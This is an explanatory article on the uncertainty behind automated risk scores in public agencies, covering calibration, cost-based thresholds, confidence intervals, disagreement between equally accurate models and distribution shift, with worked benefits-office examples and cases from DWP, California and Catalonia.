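# Uncertainty and context in automated risk recommendations: what is lost when a case falls outside the training range

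## From case record to recommendation

Public agencies use statistical models to help decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, audit a tax return or suspend a benefit payment. Such a model uses facts from a person's record to produce a risk score, an estimate of the probability of a stated outcome, such as a missed court date or an overpayment. The system compares the score with a cut-off and recommends an action, and an official then decides whether to follow the recommendation. In *Bridging the gap*, a review of machine learning in public-sector decisions, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues list child protection, fraud detection and the profiling of job seekers among its uses.

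Such models work by comparing a new case with earlier ones. Most new cases resemble earlier ones closely enough for this to work, but those that don't still receive a single number like any other, with no indication that it rests on thin or unsuitable evidence. How much goes wrong in these cases depends partly on technical factors and partly on whether the official who makes the final decision does any better than the model, which researchers dispute.

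### From the record to a score

A hypothetical benefits office pays a monthly allowance to people on low incomes and wants to find the claimants it is overpaying. Its record on each claimant contains an application form, wage reports, letters, and notes of phone calls. The model can't use most of this as it stands, so the developers pick out facts, called features, that they can store in the same form for every claimant. Here the features are declared earnings, household size, changes of address in the past year, and months since the last check. The model does not receive the rest of the record, such as a letter from an employer explaining an odd payment.

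The developers then assemble training data, which are past claims whose features and outcomes the office knows. *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Cen, 2022) describes the next step in general terms. The developers choose a family of possible models, F, and an objective, R, that measures how well a model does on the historical data. A computer searches F for the model f with the best value of R. Given the features x of a new claim, f returns a score, f(x).

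The office knows whether it overpaid someone only if somebody checked, so the outcomes in the training data depend on whom past inspectors checked. They may have checked some kinds of claimants far more than others. Updating the model with newer cases does not always help. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn that a model can influence the data on which developers later retrain it. In their example, predictive policing, patrols go where the model predicts crime, more patrols produce more arrests, and the new arrests seem to confirm the prediction whatever the true crime rate.

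A risk score can be interpreted in several ways. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, illustrates this with a weather forecast. A 20 percent chance of rain could mean that rain would fall on 20 of 100 days with the same conditions, that two meteorologists out of ten expect rain, or that a fifth of the city will get wet. The benefits office needs the first interpretation, which requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. If the model is calibrated, about 30 in 100 claims scored 0.30 involve an overpayment, as do about 60 in 100 claims scored 0.60. The office can test this by grouping checked claims by score and counting the overpayments in each group. It should not assume that the model will pass, because, as Cen and colleagues point out, the outputs of many popular neural networks are treated as probabilities simply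 because they fall between 0 and 1.

### From the score to an action

The threshold is the risk score at which the recommended action changes, and where it belongs depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the office judges that wrongly suspending a claimant does 3 units of harm and that missing an overpayment does 7, while a correct decision costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the office is overpaying this claimant. If it suspends payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. If it keeps paying, it makes a mistake with probability p. The expected costs are therefore:

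- Suspend: 3 × (1 − p)
- Keep paying: 7 × p

Suspension has the lower expected loss when 3(1 − p) < 7p. Adding 3p to both sides gives 3 < 10p, so the office should suspend when p is above 3/(3 + 7) = 0.30. At exactly 0.30, both actions have an expected loss of 2.1 units. For a claimant scored 0.20, the expected loss is 2.4 units for suspending and 1.4 for paying, so the system recommends continuing payment.

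If 100 claimants score just over 0.30, the system recommends suspending all of them, even though the office is paying about 70 correctly. The system is working as intended, because the office has decided that 70 wrongful suspensions, at 3 units of harm each, are about as bad as 30 missed overpayments at 7. Someone who thought a wrongful suspension did 14 units of harm, perhaps because the claimant has no savings and rent is due, would put the threshold at 14/(14 + 7), or about 0.67. With the same scores, the system would then recommend suspension far less often. The calculation also uses the same two harm values for everybody and treats the score as the true probability, and both assumptions are weakest for unusual claimants.

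Many agencies set the cut-off by capacity. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe a common rule in which the agency ranks people by score and intervenes for as many of the highest-scoring people as staff and money allow. An office able to check 200 claims a week would set the cut-off at the 200th-highest score, so a claimant whose circumstances had not changed could be checked in a quiet week but not in a busy one.

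The recommendation goes to an official, who can accept or override it. Some systems also allow referral, in which the system makes no recommendation and passes the case to a person. Real systems vary a good deal in what the official sees and is free to do.

### Systems in use

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a pipeline close to the invented one. People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance on their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes the model that screens these requests. The developers trained the model on the outcomes of past advances, and it uses live data from the claim to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests scored above a threshold go to staff for review, according to the legal magazine Counsel. The reviewer approves or declines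 each request without seeing the score or knowing that a model selected it. DWP mixes in requests from a control group to guard against reviewer bias.

DWP says the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. That is a real gain, but it still leaves room for many false alarms. If staff found fraud in 4 of every 100 randomly chosen requests (an invented figure), a threefold improvement would mean 12 in every 100 flagged ones, and the other 88 would come from honest claimants. Their delay is usually short, since flagged requests that staff go on to approve take a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. The savings also look modest. In a letter to MPs, covered in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's most senior official credited the model with around 7,000 rejected requests and less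 than £5 million of direct savings over three years. DWP made 1.4 million advances in 2024/25 alone. It withholds its account of how complete and representative the training data are, so the public cannot tell which claimants fall outside them.

The department is now extending the approach to claims already in payment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reports that it is testing a model that selects claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Researchers have warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. The reviews check whether a person receives the right amount. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud.

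In October 2026, the month before that news report, an MP had asked how many claims AI models referred for investigation each year and what became of them. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained no such figures but stated that DWP does not use these models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, since selection for a review comes a step before referral, but the distinction may matter little to a claimant whose review uncovers suspected fraud.

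The California Department of Technology surveyed 182 state agencies for its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), asking about systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The agencies reported six in use, after reporting none a year earlier. The department says it questioned agencies more thoroughly this time, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Some of the systems are years old. Fraud detection software at the state's employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas 2020 and New Year.

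Three of the six tools belong to California's prison and parole department. One, the California Static Risk Assessment, uses age, gender and criminal history to score a person from 1 to 5 on the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release. A score of 5 bars the person from the state's community reentry programmes and brings closer supervision on parole. Staff cannot change an automated score, and anyone disputing one must go to the county that reported the criminal history. The same score feeds a second calculation, which recommends either "Retain on Parole" or "Discharge". By then, any uncertainty in the score is no longer visible. A third tool, COMPAS, assesses rehabilitation needs, and counsellors may adjust its result if, for instance, a high score reflects a very old crime.

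### Average accuracy and the rare case

Developers usually show that a model works by reporting how often it is correct, but this figure barely changes when the model fails on rare cases. Suppose the benefits office tests its model on 10,000 claims, 100 of which come from people in some rare situation, and the model is correct on 95 percent of the other 9,900. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent if it is also correct on 95 of the rare claims, and still about 94 percent if it is wrong on all 100.

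A well-calibrated score can still be badly wrong for a rare kind of case. Suppose 1,000 claims are scored 0.20 and 200 of them turn out to involve an overpayment, as the score implies. Twenty of the 1,000 claims are of a rare kind, and 16 of those 20 are overpayments. The rate is 0.80 for the rare kind and about 0.19 for the other 980, which averages to 0.20 overall. Because 0.20 is below the threshold, the system recommends paying all 1,000. The error can just as easily run the other way, when a few claimants with almost no risk are in a group scored well above the threshold.

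Cen traces the problem to the way developers build and judge models. They usually train models to do well on average across the data, and they measure success by averages too. This is reasonable in principle, because with unlimited data and computing power the averages would cover ever narrower groups of near-identical cases, until the model that was best on average was also right about each case. But agencies never have unlimited data, and the shortfall is greatest for rare cases. In Cen's example, a driving system trained on everyday traffic can perform almost perfectly on average and fail catastrophically in an accident, because its data contain so few accidents.

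### Three kinds of exception

Cen argues that people should have a legal right to be an exception, meaning a case on which machine learning methods fail. A claimant in the benefits office can become an exception in three ways.

A claimant who worked for eleven employers last month, fosters four children and lives on a boat has few or no counterparts in the training data, though each fact might be fairly common by itself. The training range consists of the values and combinations that the data cover well. This claimant lies outside it, but the model still returns a score.

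A second claimant has ordinary features, but a fact they don't record changes her risk. Her declared earnings stopped suddenly. In past claims, that often meant the claimant had kept working without reporting it, so the model gives her a probability of 0.42. In fact, her employer closed down. A letter in her file proves it, but the model has no feature for an employer closing. A caseworker who read the letter might put the probability at 0.05.

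The last possibility is a changed relation, where the same features indicate a different level of risk in this place or period. Say the office gathered its data in large cities, where several changes of address in a year often coincided with a partner moving in unreported. It then uses the model in a seaside town where landlords let rooms over the winter and take them back for summer visitors. Tenants there move often, for reasons unrelated to their entitlement. Their features are all within the training range, but the risk scores are too high across the whole town.

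If x stands for the features, y for the outcome and z for a fact outside the record, the first claimant's x was rare in training. For the second, P(y | x, z) differs from P(y | x). In the seaside town, P(y | x) differs from its value in the training data. The office can detect the boat-dweller by comparing a new claim's features with those in the training data, but it cannot detect the closed employer or the seasonal lets this way. Checking calibration locally would reveal the town's problem once enough outcomes had come in. It would not help the woman whose employer closed, because 0.42 may be correct as an average over everyone whose features match hers.

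Cen takes a technical approach and lists four sources of exceptions, which overlap with these three kinds but do not match them one for one.

| Source of exceptions | Cen's illustration | Kind of exception it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | A medical condition that appears once in a data set | Unusual features, if the features reveal the condition; otherwise a hidden fact |
| Model capacity | A straight line fitted to a curved relationship | None of the three by itself |
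| Distribution shift | A model trained on US criminal justice data and used in the UK | Unusual features, a changed relation, or both |
| Partial observability | Graduate admissions based only on degree subject and grades, which miss relevant work experience | A hidden fact |

Model capacity differs from the other problems because the fault lies in the model. Suppose the risk of overpayment rises as a claimant takes on a second and third job, then falls with each further job. A model limited to straight lines will keep raising the score for someone with eight jobs, however many such people the data contain. A more flexible model could follow the curve, but it would need enough eight-job claimants to learn from. If there are only a few, the problem is again one of sampling.

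Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift, which call for different remedies. In the first, the mix of ages, incomes and educational backgrounds differs between the region that supplied the data and the region where an agency uses the model. In the second, which they consider harder to address, the relationship between those features and the outcome changes. Such shifts can occur over time as well as between regions. A model of unemployment becomes outdated as the labour market changes, and people who want to evade a fraud check adapt to it. DWP retrains its advances model when performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. A national performance figure would reveal a broad change of this sort, but a change confined to a single town would barely affect it.

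## What a single probability does not say

The same risk score can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. Suppose a benefits office has checked 1,000 past claims with features similar to Anna's and found overpayments in 300. Ben's features are less common, so the office has checked only 10 claims like his and found overpayments in 3. Anna and Ben both get a score of 0.30.

The office knows the rate for claims like Anna's, but not whether she is among the 30 in 100. This is outcome uncertainty, which researchers also call aleatoric uncertainty. In Ben's case, the office also has reason to doubt the rate itself, since ten claims can easily be misleading. This second kind of doubt is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

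A confidence interval gives a rough measure of how far off the rate might be. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a rate p observed in n cases, a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 puts the limits at

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Anna's 300 in 1,000 gives a range of about 0.27 to 0.33. Ben's 3 in 10 gives about 0.11 to 0.60.

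More past claims like Ben's would reduce the model uncertainty but not the outcome uncertainty. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* that outcome uncertainty falls only when developers add features or improve the ones they have. The amount of outcome uncertainty therefore depends on what the office records. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) surveyed what a probability could mean for a single person and reached the related conclusion that the most defensible version of an individual's risk is relative to a stated body of information.

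### When the missing range matters

If the office must suspend or pay today, it loses nothing by ignoring the difference between Anna and Ben. The expected costs, 3(1 − p) for suspending and 7p for paying, are linear in p, so when p is uncertain, only its average affects them. As long as 0.30 is the right average for Ben, each action has an expected cost of 2.1 units for him, as it does for Anna.

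Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, discussed the use of risk estimates to decide on preventive confinement. They argued that if the threshold for confinement lies outside the interval for a risk category, knowing the true rate would probably not change the decision. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the estimate could well lead to the wrong decision, but deciding by the estimate is still the sensible strategy.

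The situation is different if the office can learn more before deciding. Say it can ask a larger office, which has checked thousands of claims like Ben's, what rate it found. For simplicity, suppose the answer is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55.

| Rate the larger office reports | Better action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Keep paying | 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 |
| 0.55 | Suspend | 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 |
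| Average of the two | | 0.85 |

The expected loss falls from 2.1 to 0.85, so the inquiry is worth making if the staff time and any harm from the delay total less than 1.25 units. The same inquiry about Anna would save nothing if her rate is known to be 0.30, and only 0.15 units if her rate is equally likely to be 0.27 or 0.33. If a system passes on the two scores without their ranges, the office cannot tell which claimant to ask about.

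A full investigation that established whether Anna herself was receiving too much could save the entire 2.1 units, because it would also remove the uncertainty about the outcome. But it would cost far more than a phone call, and no investigation can establish in advance whether a future event, such as a missed court date, will happen.

A wide range of plausible risks doesn't always justify an inquiry. If Ben's risk were either 0.05 or 0.25, the office would keep paying him in both cases, so the inquiry would save nothing. An inquiry helps only when the plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold.

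Irreversible harm can make the range matter even when the office has to act at once. Suppose the office will decide on Ben again next month, when it will know whether his risk is 0.05 or 0.55. If it can undo a suspension, either action has an expected loss of 2.1 now and 0.85 next month, or 2.95 in total. But suppose Ben would lose his home if suspended, so that resuming payment next month would come too late to help. Suspending him now then has an expected loss of 2.1 in each month, or 4.2 in total, while the total for paying him now is still 2.95, so the office should pay. Anna's rate is known to be 0.30, so the office would learn nothing new about it by waiting, and the total is 4.2 for either action.

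Cen argues more broadly, on legal grounds, that decision makers must consider uncertainty more seriously as the possible harm grows. One precedent is *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court entitled defendants in capital cases to individualised sentencing because the death penalty is so serious and cannot be revoked. In 2012 the court extended this entitlement to juveniles facing life sentences without parole.

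Many people also dislike unknown odds for their own sake. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, they prefer an urn with 50 red balls in 100 to one with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to think the second urn holds fewer red balls. An office could build this dislike into its rule by judging each action at the least favourable end of the interval, but that would not necessarily protect claimants. If 2 of 10 similar claims were overpaid, the claimant's score is 0.20 and Wilson's interval is about 0.06 to 0.51. The worst expected loss is 3 × 0.94 = 2.82 for suspending and 7 × 0.51 = 3.57 for paying, so the cautious rule recommends suspension. The ordinary calculation, which uses the score of 0.20, recommends paying. The cautious rule hurts the claimant here because the office considers a missed overpayment worse than a wrongful suspension.

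### The dispute over individual margins of error

In 2007 the forensic psychology researchers Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that statistical tools for predicting violence are too imprecise to use on individuals. One of the tools, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts violent offenders into nine categories by score. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 offenders (35 percent) had committed another violent act, and Wilson's formula gives an interval of 27 to 44 percent for that group. To get a margin of error for one member of the group, the researchers replaced the sample size of 116 with 1. The interval widened to 3 to 91 percent, and they called the results "virtually meaningless" at the individual level.

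The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) rejected this calculation in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. Wilson's formula applies to a real sample, and a sample of one person contains either zero reoffenders or one, not 0.35. The formula is also inaccurate for very small samples. With n = 1 and a true risk of 20 percent, the supposed 95 percent interval contains the true risk only 80 percent of the time. Above all, the data are about a group, so they can only estimate the group's rate, whatever value of n is used.

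They also argued that no better formula could show how much risk varies from person to person, because each offender in the data has only one recorded outcome. In one population, everyone might have a 60 percent risk of reoffending. In another, 60 percent of people might be certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, that only one does is 0.48, and that neither does is 0.16. Because these probabilities are the same for both populations, even an enormous set of such records could not distinguish them. Repeated observations of each person could, which is why doctors can estimate one patient's own risk of a migraine or an epileptic seizure, but courts can't repeatedly release the same offender to collect such observations.

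Imrey and Dawid describe the tools' output as an "individualized" risk, meaning the average for people who share certain recorded characteristics. *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) uses a story about pennies to show how useful such an average can be. Two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether the next one drawn comes from the Denver mint. The counts match those for the violence tool's nine categories. In one jar, 19 of the first 111 draws are Denver pennies. With no other information, a sister should price a ticket that pays a dollar for a Denver penny at about 17 cents, because any other price would give the other sister an advantage. The group data give her the evidence she needs to bet on a single penny.

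In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) conceded that their method had conceptual and statistical problems but stood by their conclusion. They argued that if the margins of error for individuals weren't large, they were unknown or incalculable, which was just as unacceptable in a tool for life-and-death decisions. They blamed the developers for not using methods such as logistic regression, a standard way of relating features to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which they believed would have supplied the margins. According to Imrey and Dawid, logistic regression would not have supplied them, because a different method cannot make up for the missing repeated observations.

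The claim that margins for individuals are "incalculable" survives in a limited sense, because nobody can estimate how far people in a category differ from its average using one outcome each. But this is no reason to prefer a psychiatrist's judgement, which has the same problem. Nor does it make the average useless. Other criticisms survive more fully, and Imrey and Dawid accept several of them:

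- Small samples give unreliable rates. A later paper by Hart and Cooke used a tool built on 90 offenders, only 16 of whom had reoffended.
- Intervals come out too narrow when developers calculate them from the same data they used to choose and weight the tool's questions.
- A tool that works in one community or period may need fresh evidence before officials use it in another.
- Two tools can classify the same person differently, with no objective reason to choose one over the other.

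Larger samples would narrow the interval around an estimated probability, and better use of existing data can also narrow it. When Imrey and Dawid fitted a single curve to all nine categories, the interval for the fifth category narrowed from 0.27–0.44 to 0.27–0.35.

Mossman and Sellke argued that unspecified differences between members of a category should not affect a rational choice. That is correct when an official must decide on the information available, but it is less helpful when the official could look more closely at the person. If every member of the category has the same 60 percent risk, a closer look will achieve nothing, but if 60 percent are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to, a closer look could in principle settle the case. Past outcomes alone cannot show which situation the official is in.

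### Equally accurate models that disagree

Different versions of a single tool can also disagree, much as separate tools do. Developers make many choices that have little to do with the person being scored, such as which past cases to sample and which random numbers start the training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it is one sign of model uncertainty.

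Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often similarly accurate models agree about the same person. Their records came from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. From 17,542 releases, they built simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups, then compared 78 of them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed on 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. The models agreed this often even though they weighted the same features quite differently.

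Other studies have found more disagreement. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested decision trees on data from COMPAS, which California's prisons also use. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. About 48 percent of people received at least one conflicting prediction when the study compared 500 trees of comparable accuracy, and about 52 percent did when it compared more than two million.

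These percentages are not directly comparable with the Catalan results. A person counts as having a conflict if even one model disagrees with the rest, so adding models can raise the figure but never lower it. Singh and Castillo also required that worse indicators never lower a person's score, which ruled out some models and may have reduced disagreement. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a more informative measure for each person, the conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly, and a single disagreeing model among two million barely raises it above 0.

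Random starting values alone can cause a good deal of disagreement between models. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained neural networks on five kinds of medical image, using four network designs. For each combination they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2 percent for one design on blood cells to 50 percent for another on breast ultrasounds. In statistical tests, only two of the 1,000 networks could be distinguished in accuracy from the best in their group, so choosing the one with the highest test score would have been close to choosing at random. These rates come from images and may not hold for a benefits office's case records, but the office would face the same problem of choosing between models.

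Models can nearly agree on a claimant's risk and still recommend opposite actions. With a threshold of 0.30, scores of 0.29 and 0.31 lead to different recommendations, while scores of 0.40 and 0.90 both lead to suspension. Counting conflicting recommendations therefore picks up people near the threshold as well as people for whom there is little data. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2023) looked at the probabilities themselves. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), they too found the most variation near decision boundaries, and it disproportionately affected people from minority groups.

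Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. They cite the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and limit the argument to punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person being assessed. In their test, this approach wrongly labelled 28 percent of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with 43 percent for single models trained only for accuracy. The share of reoffenders missed rose from 17 to 31 percent. That increase is a substantial risk to public safety, although the RisCanvi model now in use missed 84 percent.

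### Estimating the uncertainty

Developers usually estimate model uncertainty by training several plausible models and measuring how much their scores differ for a given case. In an ensemble, they train perhaps five or fifty models with different random starts and average the scores. With the bootstrap, they train each model on a new sample drawn with replacement from the original cases, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Each sample represents a slightly different set of cases the office might have handled.

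Varying the training data is important for measuring how much good models disagree. In a simulation by Frohnapfel and colleagues, half the cases came from a region where the two outcomes were equally likely, so good models should split evenly there. Two hundred models trained on bootstrap samples came much closer to this even split than 10,000 models all trained on the same 8,000 cases, which greatly understated the disagreement.

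A Bayesian model starts with a probability for each possible rate and revises those probabilities as data arrive. If the office starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, Anna's 300 in 1,000 gives an average of 301/1,002, which is still 0.30. Ben's 3 in 10 gives 4/12, or 0.33. That is above the threshold, so the office would now suspend Ben's payments. A small sample can therefore affect the score as well as the range around it, and the score depends partly on what the office assumed beforehand.

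Mossman's penny example shows how much those assumptions can matter. One sister knew that their aunt had found steadily fewer Denver pennies over the years, so she used the draws from all nine jars to estimate the percentage in each. For the jar with 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws, her 95% range was 16 to 24 percent. The other sister treated each jar separately and got a range of roughly 11 to 25 percent. The narrower range is better if the trend is real, but falsely precise if the aunt misremembered.

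A full Bayesian calculation is usually impractical for large neural networks. One common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a trained network many times with parts of it randomly switched off. Meijerink and colleagues compared this method with ensembles and bootstrapped logistic regression for predicting deaths in hospital, using data from 21,139 intensive care stays. Ensembles were best at giving low uncertainty to the patients whose outcomes they predicted well, but they were poor at flagging patients unlike those in the training data.

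The uncertainty measure used by Meijerink and colleagues does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It is the entropy of the models' average probability, which is highest when the average is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Five models that all give 0.5 therefore get the same result as five that give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, because both sets average 0.5. An office using this measure couldn't tell whether the models agreed on an even chance or gave widely different probabilities.

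Variance separates outcome uncertainty from model uncertainty more cleanly. For a yes-or-no outcome with average probability p, the total variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for both Anna and Ben. If Anna's rate is known to be 0.30, all of this is outcome uncertainty. If Ben's rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, the outcome variance is 0.0475 at the lower rate and 0.2475 at the higher, an average of 0.1475. The remaining 0.0625 is the variance between the two possible rates, which measures model uncertainty. An office could store this figure beside each claimant's score with little extra work once it had trained the models.

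Even then, the estimate covers only the possibilities that the models represent. Models trained on the same city data could all score the seaside tenants too high, and models without a feature for a closed employer could all fail to account for the closure. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks got wrong in the same way. Close agreement is evidence that the choice of model made little difference, but the score could still be wrong.

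### Showing the uncertainty to officials

Some tools already report a range. Dawid gives the example of Classification of Violence Risk, software whose typical output puts a person's likelihood of violence in the coming months between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26. On Mossman's account, such a range makes sense when applied to the long-run rate among similar cases. It does not describe how much those cases differ from one another, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the person's own risk must lie within it.

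Wording affects how people interpret a probability, even when it is given without a range. Cen and colleagues note that people judge "70 percent" to be less likely than "7 out of 10". An agency that adds a range to its scores would therefore need to test how its staff interpret the new format and whether it improves their decisions.

General warnings are a weaker substitute. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court required reports containing COMPAS scores to caution judges about the tool's accuracy, including the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin's population. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3*, one of its requirements for criminal justice risk tools, calls such disclosure an important but insufficient first step. Judges may stop noticing a long warning that opens every report, and the required text does not explain how to interpret the tool's limits. Partnership on AI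 also wants users to be told how uncertain predictions are. For that information to change a decision like Ben's, the official needs the range for his case and the time to make the phone call.

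## Facts and local conditions missing from the record

A benefits office has checked 100 past claimants with identical features and found that it had overpaid 30 of them. It had overpaid only one of the 20 who did seasonal work, and 29 of the other 80. The record has no feature for seasonal work, so a model trained on these cases gives everyone with these features a score of 0.30, although the rate was 5 percent for the seasonal workers and about 36 percent for the rest.

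The score is an average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each group. For features x, outcome y and missing fact z,

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Here it comes to 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.3625 = 0.30. The model is perfectly calibrated for the 100 claimants as a group. Checking thousands more people with the same features would narrow the range around 0.30, but it would not show that there are two groups inside it. No check on the features can find the seasonal workers either, because its result will be the same for all 100. A caseworker could find them by asking what they do for a living.

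If a wrongful suspension causes 3 units of harm and a missed overpayment causes 7, suspending all 100 claimants causes 70 × 3 = 210 units, and paying them all causes 30 × 7 = 210. If the office knew who did seasonal work, it would pay those 20 and suspend the other 80, resulting in one missed overpayment and 51 wrongful suspensions, or 7 + (51 × 3) = 160 units. That is 50 units less, so asking about seasonal work is worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than half a unit per claimant.

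Developers could still easily overlook this fact if they keep only the features that most improve average accuracy. Knowing it would reduce the variance of the outcome by only 7 percent, from 0.21 to about 0.194, so most of the uncertainty about individual claimants would remain.

### The same record in another place

Suppose the office uses its model in a seaside town, where 80 of every 100 people with this record do seasonal work. The rates within each group are the same as before, but the overall rate for the record is now 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.3625, or about 11 percent. The model's score of 0.30 is nearly three times that rate. Researchers also call this kind of changed relation a Y|X shift.

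*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes the general mechanism, in which a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs from place to place. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rose with a feature within every place, but a model trained on pooled data from all the places predicted that it would fall. Adding summary statistics for each place, such as the feature's local average, corrected the direction. Adding another feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

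The missing fact can also be a rule. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting which households receive food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with the same income and size may have different outcomes only because they live in different states. Asking them more about their circumstances wouldn't explain the difference.

Developers have standard tests for accuracy under changed conditions, including the 15 tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, but a loss of accuracy doesn't show its cause on its own. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the causes in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their method compares a model's errors on combinations of features found both where it was trained and in the new place. If the model makes more errors on those combinations in the new place,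 the relation between features and outcome has changed. The rest of the loss comes from a different mix of people or cases.

They found 169 moves, mostly between US states, that lowered a model's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. In 87 percent of these (80 percent according to the paper's introduction), a changed relation accounted for over half of the loss. They picked the moves below to show a range of patterns. The models in these examples use XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

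| Prediction | Move | Points of accuracy lost | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
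| Income of $50,000 or more | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is an artificial test in which the researchers changed only the mix of ages. They also compared demographic groups in five older datasets, including COMPAS, by training a model on the largest group by sex and race and testing it on the smallest. The relation between features and outcome seemed to carry over fairly well between these groups. A model that an agency has checked across demographic groups could therefore still perform poorly in another region.

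Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the usual cause, and the move to Puerto Rico partly supports this. The relation had changed most for graduates in fields such as management, law and education. Jobs in these fields depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census feature for English proficiency. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota. The researchers present the example as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and someone had to know enough about Puerto Rico to guess what was missing.

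When nobody can guess what the record is missing, an agency can collect outcomes locally. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 transfers of a model from one US state to another, across three prediction tasks using census data. They rewrote each person's record as plain sentences and used a language model to turn the sentences into a long list of numbers. A small neural network made the prediction from those numbers. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for some of the missing facts.

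Among moves with a clear winner, this approach beat the conventional methods 85 percent of the time for income but only 45 percent of the time for public health insurance. Retraining the small network on just 32 people from the new state, with known outcomes, helped more where the relation had changed most. For public health insurance, the average gain was 1.2 points across all moves and 5.4 points across the 500 with the largest change.

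A benefits office could check a few dozen local claims before relying on a model in a new town, which would take little work. This might bring the scores for the whole town down to about the right level, but seasonal workers would still get the same score as everyone else with the same record.

### Revising a rule before the decision

An official can respond to a missing fact while the case is still open. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) bases a theory on this difference between officials and algorithms. It draws on the work of the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, judges, teachers and others who apply policy to people directly. Lipsky argued that these officials in effect make policy, because no written rule covers every situation they meet. For example, if police officers never ticket drivers who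 are slightly over the speed limit, the real limit is higher than the one on the sign.

Suppose a benefit rule counts everyone living at an address as part of the household, and a claimant's brother is sleeping on the sofa while he recovers from an operation. A caseworker can consider what the rule is for and decide, before settling the claim, that a temporary guest doesn't count. A trained model applies the rule it has already learned, which changes only if someone notices the mistake and the developers retrain the model. By then it may have made the same mistake many times. Alkhatib and Bernstein call this lag a "loop-and-a-half" delay.

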